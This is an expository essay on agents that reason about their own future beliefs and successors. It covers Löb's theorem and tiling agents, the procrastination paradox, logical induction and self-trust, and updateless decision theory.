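Planning programs that reason about what agents believe have usually assumed that the world stays the same unless an agent acts on it. In one such model, an agent that loses sight of something has a justified belief that it has not changed. Hu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Static Assumptions*, point out that this assumption is unrealistic for a falling ball or a moving car. Their program lets an agent extrapolate from what it has seen. For example, an agent that saw a quantity at 1 in the first step and 3 in the third, but did not see it in the second and fourth, may believe that it was 2 and 4 in those steps.

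The person who sets up the problem must supply an extrapolation rule that meets two conditions. The rule may never contradict a value the agent has observed, and it must give the same results if the agent feeds its own extrapolations back in as observations. An agent that fills in the 2 must therefore still expect the 4. Hu and colleagues prove that under these conditions an agent's beliefs are consistent and satisfy both introspection principles.

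They illustrate the system with a thief who is driving away from the police at a steady speed. When he goes behind an obstruction, he can work out where the police will expect him to reappear. He accelerates to 200 km/h, and they wait for him in the wrong place. The police follow the pattern in their evidence, so their belief is justified in the model's sense, but it is false. The thief can exploit it because he predicted it correctly.

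A planner can use the same method to predict its own beliefs at the end of a plan, including beliefs about things it will not be able to see by then. Those predictions have the same weakness as the police's belief. If the planner has the wrong rule for how something moves, it will correctly predict what it will believe, but that belief will be false. The program also treats what an agent sees as transparent, since it requires that an agent given only what it sees would still see exactly the same things.

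### Agents that run a copy of themselves

A POMDP planner computes what it would do in each belief state while it is making the plan. A BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent already has a plan written by a programmer. It chooses among ready-made options for reaching its goals, in an order of preference that the programmer has set. In *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents*, Hübner, Burattini and colleagues (2025) let such an agent find out before it acts whether its plan suits its environment.

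In their example, an agent on a grid always prefers the free square nearest to its destination. This works until the agent meets a wall. It then steps to the right, finds that the nearest free square to the destination is now the one it just left, steps back, and repeats this forever. To foresee such a failure, the agent places a copy of itself in a simulated grid and lets the copy follow its usual preferences. If the copy returns to a square it already visited, the agent knows that its plan would fail.

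This kind of forecast takes little computation. A planner that considers every possible action must examine a number of futures that grows exponentially with the plan's length, while an agent that knows its own preferences has only one future to follow. If that future is bad, the agent looks for a point where it could take a less preferred option and then return to its usual behaviour.

Hübner and colleagues tested three versions of this search. On a grid with a straight wall, an agent that left its usual path as early as possible reached the destination in 15 moves after examining 8,414 simulated states. One that left it as late as possible needed 19 moves but examined only 2,578 states. A version in between needed 15 moves and examined 6,415 states. An agent that could foresee the failure but could not search for alternatives stayed where it was.

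These results assume a perfect simulation of a world that changes only when the agent acts. In a second set of experiments, walls appeared and disappeared at random. The agent still predicted a single future, using the most likely result of each action. It multiplied the probabilities of the steps to judge how far it could trust the forecast, and stopped looking ahead when the product fell below a set level. For instance, if each step is 95% certain and the level is 0.9, the agent can look only two steps ahead.

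With the level at 0.9, the agent did worst when walls changed occasionally. When they changed in about one cycle in ten, it crossed the grid within the computing-time limit in only 30% of runs, because it spent so long searching for ways round them. A lower level worked better in those conditions. When walls changed in about half of the cycles or more, looking ahead brought little benefit. An agent that moved at random whenever it foresaw a problem found paths of about the same length without using computing time to search for a way round. Hübner and colleagues caution that the exact figures apply only to their grid.

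The agent in these experiments sees the whole grid, so its forecasts are about what it will do and do not involve learning anything new. However, the copy that the agent runs in the authors' software has all of the agent's beliefs, plans and intentions, and it reasons in the same way, except that it cannot foresee the future. If it could, it would have to run a copy of its own, which would run another, and so on.

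The agent therefore predicts what it would do without foresight. Suppose the copy walks into a trap on the tenth move. The real agent looks ahead again at every step as the grid changes, so it might have noticed the trap on the eighth move and gone round it. Its forecast is then too pessimistic, and it may abandon a good path. To correct this, the agent would need to reason about a later self that reasons as well as it does now, and to trust that self's conclusions.

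## Agents that must prove their later reasoning sound

An agent can run a copy of itself and watch the copy reach its conclusions, but it cannot do this with a later self that will have more data or more time to think. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) asks how an agent that acts only on what it can prove could approve such a successor.

Suppose a program controls the valves on a chemical tank and may take an action only after proving the action is safe. An engineer offers it a faster version of itself that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. Installing the new version is also an action, so the old version must first prove that installing it is safe.

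The old version can't list everything the new version will do, because the new version will respond to temperatures that nobody has measured yet and find proofs that the old version would take too long to find. The old version can predict only that the new one won't open a valve without a proof that opening it is safe. To conclude that opening the valve will actually be safe, the old version also needs the general principle that whatever its successor proves is true.

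If the successor gave the old version a finished proof, the old version could check it line by line and accept it, since they share the same axioms. The difficulty is with proofs the old version has not seen. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* calls an agent Vingean if it can choose an action without planning everything it will do afterwards. The planner listening for the tiger is not Vingean, because she works out in advance what to do in every belief state she could reach. An agent with limited computing power usually has to be Vingean. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, want an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is.

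### Löb's theorem

Let T be the theory that both versions use, and suppose it is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. T ⊢ φ means that T proves φ. Gödel showed how to number formulas and proofs so that T can express claims about proofs as claims about numbers. Let □φ be the sentence of T that expresses "there is a proof of φ in T". The old version needs to prove □φ → φ for every φ that its successor might rely on.

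Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a theory proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it already proves φ. In symbols:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ, because T can check a finished proof.
- (b) T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.
- (c) T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).

It also uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.

1. Assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ.
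2. Construct a sentence ψ that says "if I am provable, then φ". So T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
3. By (a), T proves that the left-to-right half of step 2 is provable. Applying (c) twice gives T ⊢ □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
4. By (b), T ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ. Together with step 3, this gives T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
5. From steps 1 and 4, T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
6. That is what ψ says, so by step 2, T ⊢ ψ.
7. By (a), T ⊢ □ψ.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T ⊢ φ.

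If T proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ, then by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence, including 0 = 1, so its proofs are worthless. Restricting φ to claims about safety doesn't help. If the old version can prove, for each action, that the action is safe if its safety is provable, then it can prove that every action is safe, including opening all the valves at once.

The old version also cannot prove that its successor will never find a proof that some dangerous action is safe. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so showing that T fails to prove even one sentence would show that T is consistent. T's consistency is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem T can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. No consistent theory of this kind can therefore prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

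Proof differs from knowledge in two ways. Philosophers dispute KK, but its counterpart for proof, fact (b), holds for every theory of this kind. Also, anyone who understands the word "know" can conclude in advance that whatever they come to know will be true, while an agent that reasons in T cannot conclude in advance that everything it proves will be true, even if it will be.

### Successors with weaker theories

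One response to this "Löbian obstacle" is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus, for every sentence φ, the axiom that if Tₙ proves φ, then φ is true. These axioms cause no contradiction, because Löb's theorem only concerns a theory's trust in its *own* proofs. A program that reasons in T₅ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T₄, which can approve one that reasons in T₃, and so on down to T₀, where no further successor can be approved.

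Starting with a stronger theory allows more handovers, but still only finitely many. Suppose the first program's theory contains T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. It can approve a successor that uses any of them, but it has to pick a particular Tₙ, and then only n further handovers can follow. Each successor also reasons with a weaker theory than its predecessor. That may make no practical difference to a decision about a valve, but an engineer who wants to keep improving the program would have to weaken its logic every time.

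The software project *climber* instead lets a system's logic grow stronger. A proposer, which would be a language model in the full version, suggests new axioms with a certificate that they are sound, meaning they lead only to true conclusions. A small checker admits the axioms only if the certificate is valid in a separate language. This avoids the descent, but the separate language, like T, can't prove its own soundness, so the engineers have to accept it without such a proof.

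### A task that every version leaves to the next

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show that simple approaches to self-modification fail in one of two ways. Either the agent cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites of itself, or its reasoning allows it to put off an important task forever. The second failure can arise when there is no limit on how many times the task can be handed to a successor.

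Herreshoff found a way to remove the limit, known as Marcello's Waterfall. It is an infinite series of theories, U₀, U₁, U₂, ..., in which each proves that the next is sound. Each Uₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and the statement that if none of the first n proofs in standard set theory ends in a contradiction, then whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true. A program that reasons in Uₙ can check those n proofs and so establish that Uₙ₊₁ is sound. But it can't prove that set theory will never produce a contradiction, so it can't rule out that some later theory will fail to prove the next one sound. This uncertainty keeps the theories consistent, provided that set theory is consistent.

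Suppose a new version of the tank program takes over each day, and version n reasons in Uₙ. Some version has to flush the tank once, on any day. Each version flushes it unless it can prove that a later version will. Version n can reason as follows.

1. If version n + 1 flushes the tank, then a later version than me flushes it.
2. If version n + 1 does not flush it, that is because Uₙ₊₁ proves that a version after n + 1 will.
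3. Whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true. So in that case too, a later version than me flushes the tank.
4. Either way, I can leave it alone.

Every version can give this argument, so nobody ever flushes the tank. This is the procrastination paradox. Each version has proved that someone will flush the tank, which is false, even though its theory is consistent. For any given day, it could also prove by the same argument that that day's version won't flush the tank. But it can't combine these infinitely many results into a single proof that nobody ever will, so it never derives a contradiction.

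Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong showing that this does not depend on how the waterfall is built. If every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). The statement that somebody flushes the tank is true in such a model because the flushing happens on a day numbered with one of these extra numbers, and that day never arrives.

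The same reasoning is harmless when there is a deadline. If the series of versions ended on day 30, version 30 would have no successor to leave the job to, so it would flush the tank itself, and the earlier versions would have been right to wait.

### Trusting a successor with some things only

A program would still be useful if it could trust its successor never to do harm but couldn't leave it unfinished tasks. The Consistency Waterfall changes Herreshoff's series so that each theory proves only that the next is consistent. This is enough for claims such as "the tank never exceeds 90 degrees", provided that the theories can compute what happens on any given day. Suppose a successor proved this claim and it were false. The tank would then exceed 90 degrees on some particular day, and the successor's theory could prove that too, so the theory would be inconsistent.

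This reasoning doesn't work for "somebody will flush the tank". If that claim is false, no single day's events disprove it, so a consistent theory can still prove it. A program in the Consistency Waterfall therefore can't rely on its successor's proof that somebody will flush the tank, and has to flush it itself. That seems the right way to divide the trust, but each version still has to use a different theory from the one before.

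Parametric polymorphism, later renamed model polymorphism, lets every version use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for a whole number that it does not specify. For every φ, it has the axiom

□φ(κ) → (κ > 0 → φ(κ − 1)).

Suppose each version may act only if it has proved that the tank will be safe for the next κ days. Today's version knows that tomorrow's will have proved "safe for κ days from tomorrow". By the axiom, it can conclude "safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow". If it also proves that the tank is safe today, it has the κ days it needs. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.) The theory contains no contradiction, because the axiom is true whichever ordinary number κ stands for. When κ is 0, the axiom holds trivially, so everything the theory proves is true. That makes the axiom true when κ is 1, and so on.

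Polymorphism also avoids the procrastination paradox. Suppose each version has to prove that somebody will flush the tank today or within the following κ days. Today's version cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, so it can meet this requirement only by flushing the tank today.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* lists several things that these agents still can't do. In the imitation problem, two copies of a program control identical tanks, and one has spent an hour proving that it is safe to open a certain valve. The other could save an hour by relying on that proof. A polymorphic program can't do this, because its copy's proof of "safe for κ days" lets it conclude only "safe for κ − 1 days", which is one day less than it needs.

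A commenter on the list questions whether a program *should* imitate in such cases. If an infallible predictor told the program that it was about to open all the valves, the program could infer that it must have proved this safe, and open them for that reason. The list now specifies that the copy must have reached the decision by its own reasoning, not by imitation. This removes the objection, but the program then has to establish how its copy reached the decision.

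A program can have the same difficulty with its own past. Suppose it runs out of memory and writes a theorem φ in an external notebook. A week later, it reads the entry and infers that it must have proved φ, which gives it □φ. But it cannot infer φ from □φ. The spaghetti eater, by contrast, can simply believe the diary entry she finds.

Nik Weaver suggested that the program *act* on □φ, □□φ, or φ with any number of boxes in front, just as it would act on φ, without adding φ to its theory. This works for the notebook. But the program still can't trust a copy or a successor, because it can prove only that the other has proved φ with some number of boxes in front, and it would need to know how many.

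A program with strict safety rules may even choose to destroy itself, because it can't prove that it will stay safe. The waterfall programs avoid this by turning themselves into the next version, but they choose to do so every time they examine their own code. A polymorphic program can leave itself unchanged. Yudkowsky objected that it manages this only on a technicality, since it trusts its later self only because it is later. The passage of time makes the change that a waterfall program has to make by rewriting itself.

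### Whether trust has to mean proof

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle comes from a bad definition of trust. According to the essay, no agent can prove that even its *present* reasoning is sound, because soundness depends on how the agent's symbols relate to the world. A chess program whose rules omit castling can follow those rules perfectly and still reach false conclusions about a game. Every agent that acts on its reasoning must therefore believe, without proof, that its reasoning is sound. The essay calls this a metalogical belief. An agent with this belief will expect a proof to be correct no matter who found it, so it can leave the search for proofs to a successor.

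The essay concedes that adding this belief to the agent's axioms would make them inconsistent. Instead, it places the belief outside the logic, where the agent holds it with less than certainty and tests it against experience. If a conclusion turns out to be false, the agent can revise its axioms, its interpretation of the symbols, or its view of where its logic applies.

In an exchange below the essay, a critic asks what the agent would do differently because of this belief. If the belief doesn't affect how the agent chooses its actions, the agent will still refuse to install its successor. If it does, the agent is using a stronger logic, the old one plus the claim that the old one is sound. The agent can then trust a successor that uses the old logic but not one that uses the stronger logic, which brings back the descending series of theories.

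The critic suggests distinguishing an agent's "aliefs", the principles that guide its actions, from its "beliefs", the principles it would endorse if asked. For an agent that runs on logic, the two can't be the same, because a consistent theory can't prove its own soundness. The essay's author replies that the agent and its successor could both have the stronger logic but accept only proofs in the weaker one. The critic thinks this either deliberately makes the successor less capable or leaves the first agent unable to approve it.

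By the end, the author and the critic disagree mainly about the word "trust". The author thinks a definition on which an agent fails to trust itself must be wrong. The critic takes trust to mean willingness to rely on someone for an important task, and points out that the simple agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper lack this willingness. The author accepts all the mathematics but denies that it presents an obstacle. Much later, the critic admits having been too stubborn about the definition, since the original paper says only that Löb's theorem *naively* seems to be an obstacle.

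The author is right that proof is an unreasonable standard for trust, since nobody proves their own reasoning sound before making a plan. But anyone who has to write the program must still answer the critic's question. One possible answer is a rule that lets the tank program install any successor with the same axioms and safety requirement, even though it can't prove that this is safe. This seems to add little risk, because the successor's actions will be safe if the axioms are sound, and if they aren't, the old version was already in danger of making the same mistakes.

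The engineers have to decide in advance which kinds of successor such a rule covers, because the program can't work this out for itself. The rule should also cover only the avoidance of harm. If each version could also decide not to flush the tank because its successor judged that somebody would, the procrastination paradox would return, even though no version had proved anything false.

Another way to relax the standard is to replace proof with probability. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noting that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

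### A student who cannot prove that he is consistent

Kritchman and Raz (2010), in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, found that the student's argument against a surprise exam is closely related to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They begin by proving the theorem with a similar argument. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the number x. Gregory Chaitin had shown that for any consistent theory T of the relevant kind, there is a length L such that T never proves K(x) > L for any particular number x.

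1. Consider the numbers from 0 to 2^(L+1). There are too few programs of L bits or less to print them all, so K(x) is greater than L for at least one of them. Let m be how many such numbers there are.
2. Suppose m is 1. Then T can prove that each of the other numbers has a short program, by running the programs. It can conclude that the one remaining number has none.
3. By Chaitin's result, T cannot prove this if it is consistent. So if T is consistent, m is at least 2.
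4. Suppose T could prove its own consistency. Then it could prove that m is at least 2, and use the same reasoning to prove that m is at least 3, then 4, and so on.
5. Eventually it would prove that m is larger than the total number of numbers on the list, which is a contradiction. So T cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

Here m corresponds to the day of the exam, and the argument rules out values of m one at a time, as the student rules out days.

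Kritchman and Raz then apply the theorem to the exam, treating what the student knows as what he can prove from the teacher's announcement. On the simplest reading, the teacher announces that there will be an exam on one of five days, and that if the student can prove the night before which day it is, it will not be on that day. The elimination argument then succeeds, and the announcement contradicts itself. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so on Tuesday evening the student can prove both that the exam is on Wednesday and that it is on Thursday. Kritchman and Raz conclude that being able to prove something in this way isn't the same as knowing it.

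They therefore say that the student knows the exam is on Wednesday only if he can prove that it is and cannot prove that it is on any other day. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses suggested an equivalent reading in 1986, but their analysis did not use Gödel's theorem.

On this reading, the student's argument fails at its first step, ruling out Friday. If Thursday passes without an exam, he can prove that it is on Friday. To rule out Friday, he must also show that he can't prove it is on some other day, which amounts to showing that his assumptions, including the announcement, are consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, he can't prove this from those assumptions. He can prove only that *if* they are consistent, the exam is not on Friday. He therefore can't rule out Thursday, because he would need to prove unconditionally on Wednesday evening that the exam is on Thursday. Kritchman and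 Raz conclude that the exam can't be on Friday if the student believes his assumptions are consistent, but that it can be on any other day.

Adding consistency as an axiom would not rescue the argument. The student would then be reasoning from a larger set of assumptions, and if the announcement concerned what he can prove from the larger set, he would have to prove that set consistent.

This explains why a student who equates knowing with proving can't complete the argument. It helps less with the version of the paradox that Chow analyses, which includes the rule that whatever people know is true. A student who knows this rule also knows that he will never know a contradiction, so he doesn't need a separate proof of consistency. In Hall's version, too, the student needs only a justified belief, not a proof.

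The consistency assumption resembles Hall's confidence principle, on which people can expect their justified beliefs to stay justified. Each lets the student rely, on Sunday, on what he will be able to conclude later in the week, and without it he can't extend his argument from the last day to the earlier ones. Both seem too obvious to mention, but the student may be unable to establish either, even if nothing will go wrong with his reasoning.

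They fail for different reasons, though. The confidence principle fails because the student can lose a justified belief as the days pass, whereas anything he can prove from his assumptions on Sunday he can still prove from them on Thursday. By fact (b), he can even prove that what he has proved is provable. The closest counterpart of the confidence principle is therefore true of proof, but he has no guarantee that he will not also prove the opposite.

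A stronger starting position helps only with the confidence principle. Hall's student can justifiably expect to stay justified if his credence in the announcement is high enough. But the proving student cannot use any consistent set of axioms, however strong, to prove that same set consistent. Hall's student can also decide in advance what to do if too many days go by. The proving student can't get a similar warning from his own proofs of consistency, because he could prove his axioms consistent only if they were inconsistent.

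## Agents that forecast their own future probabilities

An agent that cannot prove that its later reasoning will be sound may still be able to estimate the probability that it will reach a given conclusion. But some forecasts about one's own future knowledge are impossible, and Karl Popper concluded from this that nobody can predict the course of history.

### Popper and the machine that does the opposite

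Popper gave the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. He defended the second premise by writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". An article in Mises Wire explains that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it.

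This is right about knowledge of a particular claim. Suppose a chemist knows today that she will know tomorrow that a compound is toxic. Whatever people know is true, so the compound is toxic. If she draws this conclusion, she knows it today, so she can't discover it tomorrow.

The argument does not apply to beliefs that may be false. Someone about to take LSQ can know that she will believe she can fly without believing it now. The argument is also consistent with the chemist knowing today that by tomorrow she will know *whether* the compound is toxic. If her credence that it is toxic is 0.3 and she is sure that a test will show whether it is, her credence that she will know tomorrow that it is toxic is also 0.3. Popper's argument therefore rules out knowing the full content of a discovery in advance, but people can still assign probabilities to what the discovery will be.

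Popper also claimed to have proved that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, traces this proof to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and gives an example. A predictor that knows every physical law and has unlimited computing power must forecast which of two bulbs on a box, one red and one blue, will light at noon. At 11:59 the predictor presses the button for the colour it expects. A circuit in the box, the "Negator", detects which button was pressed and lights the other bulb, so every forecast is false even if the universe is deterministic.

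A question can have the same effect without a separate machine. The blog post *Laplace's Demon* (2014) describes a theorem in which someone asks a predictor, in effect, "Will you fail to answer yes to this question?" Either answer is wrong, because the predictor doesn't fail if it answers yes and does fail if it answers no.

Takács reports three conditions that Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, consider necessary for the paradox of predictability. The predictor must be part of the universe, the system it is predicting must learn of the forecast, and that system must then act contrary to the forecast. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael notes that it is not hard to show that a device that defies forecasts in this way is physically possible. Takács concludes that scientific determinism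 contradicts itself, whereas *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable.

A planner doesn't have to settle that dispute. The predictor in front of the box still knows that if it presses blue, the red bulb will light, but it can't announce a correct forecast to a machine that then does the opposite. Most plans don't face this problem. The traveller's guess about her platform, for example, has no effect on the departure board. But a forecast can sometimes affect the outcome, since someone who feels sure that she will finish a report by Friday may relax and miss the deadline.

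Now suppose the machine accepts a probability for "blue" and lights the blue bulb only if that probability is below 0.5, so each forecast is on the wrong side of 0.5. If the predictor announces exactly 0.5 every day, the red bulb lights every day, and the forecasts are badly off. If it announces 0.499 on half the days and 0.501 on the other half, the blue bulb lights on half the days. The forecasts then match the overall frequency to within a thousandth, although anyone who can read the third decimal place can tell which bulb will light.

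### Putting prices on unproved claims

The rules of probability used so far give every necessary truth a credence of 1, so they don't allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. Someone who has not worked out the 87,653rd digit of π may be unsure whether it is a 7. If it is, the rules require her to be as sure of this as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them.

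The algorithm receives a slowly growing list of theorems. On day n, it gives each sentence φ a probability Pₙ(φ), which serves as the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. Traders may buy and sell at these prices. A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to how much it can ever lose but no limit to how much it can gain, judging its shares by what the theorems so far leave open. A *logical inductor* is any series of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. ("Efficient" means that the time a trader needs to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.)

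For example, suppose the market prices two claims for each number n, one that a certain program outputs 0 on input n and one that it outputs 1. At most one claim in each pair can be true. If the market keeps pricing both at 60 cents, a trader can sell one share of each every day for $1.20 and never owe more than $1 on the pair, gaining at least 20 cents a day without running the program. An inductor must therefore learn, without waiting for the program's output, to give such pairs probabilities that add up to no more than 1.

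This requirement is weaker than immunity to Dutch books. The bookmaker who bet with the patient needed to win only once to show that something was wrong with her credences, whereas a trader may win money from an inductor for a while, as long as the trader cannot keep winning forever.

To set each day's prices, the algorithm takes a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one large trader. It then looks for prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because of a fixed point argument. Consider a rule that raises the price of each share by the number the trader wants to buy, or lowers it by the number the trader wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. The traders' orders must vary continuously with prices, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the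 trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit.

Gödel's theorem prevents an inductor from proving its own axioms consistent, but probability also lets it have some trust in them. Suppose the axioms are consistent, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. On day n, the inductor assigns some probability to the claim that no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer leads to a contradiction, and this probability approaches 1 as n grows. Its probability that there is no contradiction of *any* length converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The student who couldn't prove his assumptions consistent could similarly become almost sure that no proof he had time to write would lead to a contradiction.

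### An inductor's beliefs about its present probabilities

An inductor can assign probabilities to sentences about its own prices. Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a series of sentences that an efficient program can list, and let a and b be two probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any efficiently computable series of margins δₙ that shrink to zero, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to zero, such that:

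- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is not between a − δₙ and b + δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") < εₙ.

In clear cases, the inductor learns to be almost sure whether its probability is in a given range. This comes close to both positive and negative introspection for justified belief in the threshold sense. The inductor may be unsure which side of the threshold its probability is on only when the probability is very near the threshold, and the region where this can happen shrinks over time.

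Self-knowledge of this kind seems to invite the Negator's trick. For a probability p, consider the sentence χₙ, "my probability for this sentence on day n is below p":

χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < p.

If the inductor gives χₙ a probability below p, the sentence is true. Otherwise it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Pₙ(χₙ) → p as n → ∞.

Suppose p is 0.8. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, traders would know the share was going to pay a dollar and would buy it. If the price were clearly above 80 cents, they would know the share was worthless and would sell it. The price therefore settles so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

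Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks you for the probability that, at 10 tomorrow morning, your probability for this very claim will be below 80%. Your probability rises as you become more confident that it will be below 80%, and falls as you become more confident that it won't. Someone with enough computing power could check the answer afterwards, but 0.8 is a sensible probability beforehand. By the same reasoning, an inductor that played against the box with the two bulbs would end up with a probability very close to 0.5. It couldn't reliably predict the colour on a particular day, but its probabilities would still be reasonable.

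### Its expectations about its later probabilities

Let f(n) be a day later than n, and let Eₙ be the value that the inductor expects on day n for some quantity. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)],

where ≈ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. This is an approximate version of the expectation principle, for changes of mind that come from thinking longer. Suppose the inductor gives a probability of 0.10 to some distant digit of π being a 7, and expects to have computed the digit by day f(n). Its probability will then be close to 1 or close to 0. It expects 1 with a probability of 0.10 and 0 with a probability of 0.90, which averages to its present 0.10. It can already plan what to do in either case, though it cannot know today which case it will be in.

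The result on self-trust concerns what the inductor should think now, on the supposition that it will later find a claim likely. Let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Let Ind(x > p) work like a dimmer switch, which is 0 when x is p or less, 1 when x is above p by more than a tiny margin, and rises steadily in between. The margin may shrink to zero over time. Then

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)] ≳ p · Eₙ[Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)],

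where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero. Dividing both sides by the last factor gives, roughly,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p.

For example, an inductor may give a conjecture a low probability today. But conditional on its later giving the conjecture a probability above 0.95, its present probability for the conjecture is at least about 0.95. This has the same form as the weaker kind of trust that Dorst and his co-authors defend. Applying the result to not-φ gives a corresponding upper bound on the conditional probability of φ.

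Reflection requires more than this. If an agent supposes that its later probability for a sentence will be exactly p, then on that supposition its present probability must also be exactly p. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on logical inductors, notes that they lack this exact form of self-trust and that it would not be quite desirable. Consider the sentence "my probability for this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so on that supposition the inductor should now give it a probability near 0, not 0.5. If the inductor supposes only that its later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it should give the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. The theorem uses the dimmer switch because a sharp cut-off would make the result false for such sentences.

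After Ann glanced at the unmarked clock, her credence was also a sign that the opposite was true. But her two possible credences in "even", 1/3 and 2/3, are so far apart that treating them as approximate would not make them trustworthy. The inductor's reversal appears only when it supposes that it knows its later probability more precisely than it can predict it.

The self-trust theorem has limits that matter to a planner. Dividing both sides works only if the supposition is not too unlikely. If the inductor becomes ever more certain that its later probability will *not* be above p, both sides approach zero, and we learn little from the theorem about what the inductor would believe if that probability did turn out to be above p. The theorem also assumes that the later probabilities come from the same algorithm, so it gives no reason to trust them after someone has damaged the computer, which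 would be the machine's equivalent of taking LSQ.

All these results hold only in the long run, which is their most serious limit. They guarantee that errors shrink, but not that errors will be small by any particular day. If someone replaced an inductor's probabilities for the first million days with nonsense, it would still count as a logical inductor. So an inductor may eventually be right to trust its later probabilities, but a planner with a deadline can't tell whether that time has come. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also point out that it makes no decisions, not even about what to think about next.

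### Whether to leave the later self free to choose

An agent can trust its later beliefs completely and still not want its later self to act on them. In the counterfactual mugging puzzle, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $10. If it lands tails, he gives you $100, but only if he predicts that you would have paid had it landed heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs you $10.

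An agent that updates on "heads" and then chooses the best action will refuse to pay. So before the toss it has reason to bind its later self, as Ulysses did, even though that self will be perfectly right about how the coin landed. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, or UDT, has no such reason. It always chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, evaluating it with its original credences. On observing o, it takes the action a that maximises

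E(u, given that I do a on observing o),

where u is how good the outcome is and E uses the credences the agent had before observing anything.

Demski and colleagues ask when such an agent would leave its later self unchanged. In one version of UDT, the agent starts by choosing a complete plan that covers every possible observation. It then gains nothing from changing itself, as long as its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it decides. But this hardly counts as trust, since the agent has already made all its decisions in a single calculation.

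The version they concentrate on chooses each action only when it is needed, and its separate choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice. Its memory of the first press is erased before the second, but it knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks that its other choice is red with probability q, pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q) dollars, so it presses red if q is above 2/3. It may do this both times and get $5 instead of $10, which would give it good reason to rewire itself.

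Demski and colleagues assume that such problems do not arise. The program that runs a chemical tank can illustrate their main argument. Today, it could hard-wire itself to open valve 2 if the pressure is high tomorrow.

1. Hard-wiring valve 2 is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so and then choosing to open valve 2 tomorrow. *(This assumes that the world does not care how the program decides.)*
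2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an action today and an action tomorrow.
3. Suppose that tomorrow the program will do its part of the best combination, whatever that is. On this supposition, it expects at least the full value of the best combination. *(Demski and colleagues call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax.)*
4. Tomorrow's part of the best combination is also the action that looks best when the program considers tomorrow's choice alone. *(This assumes that the choices fit together.)*
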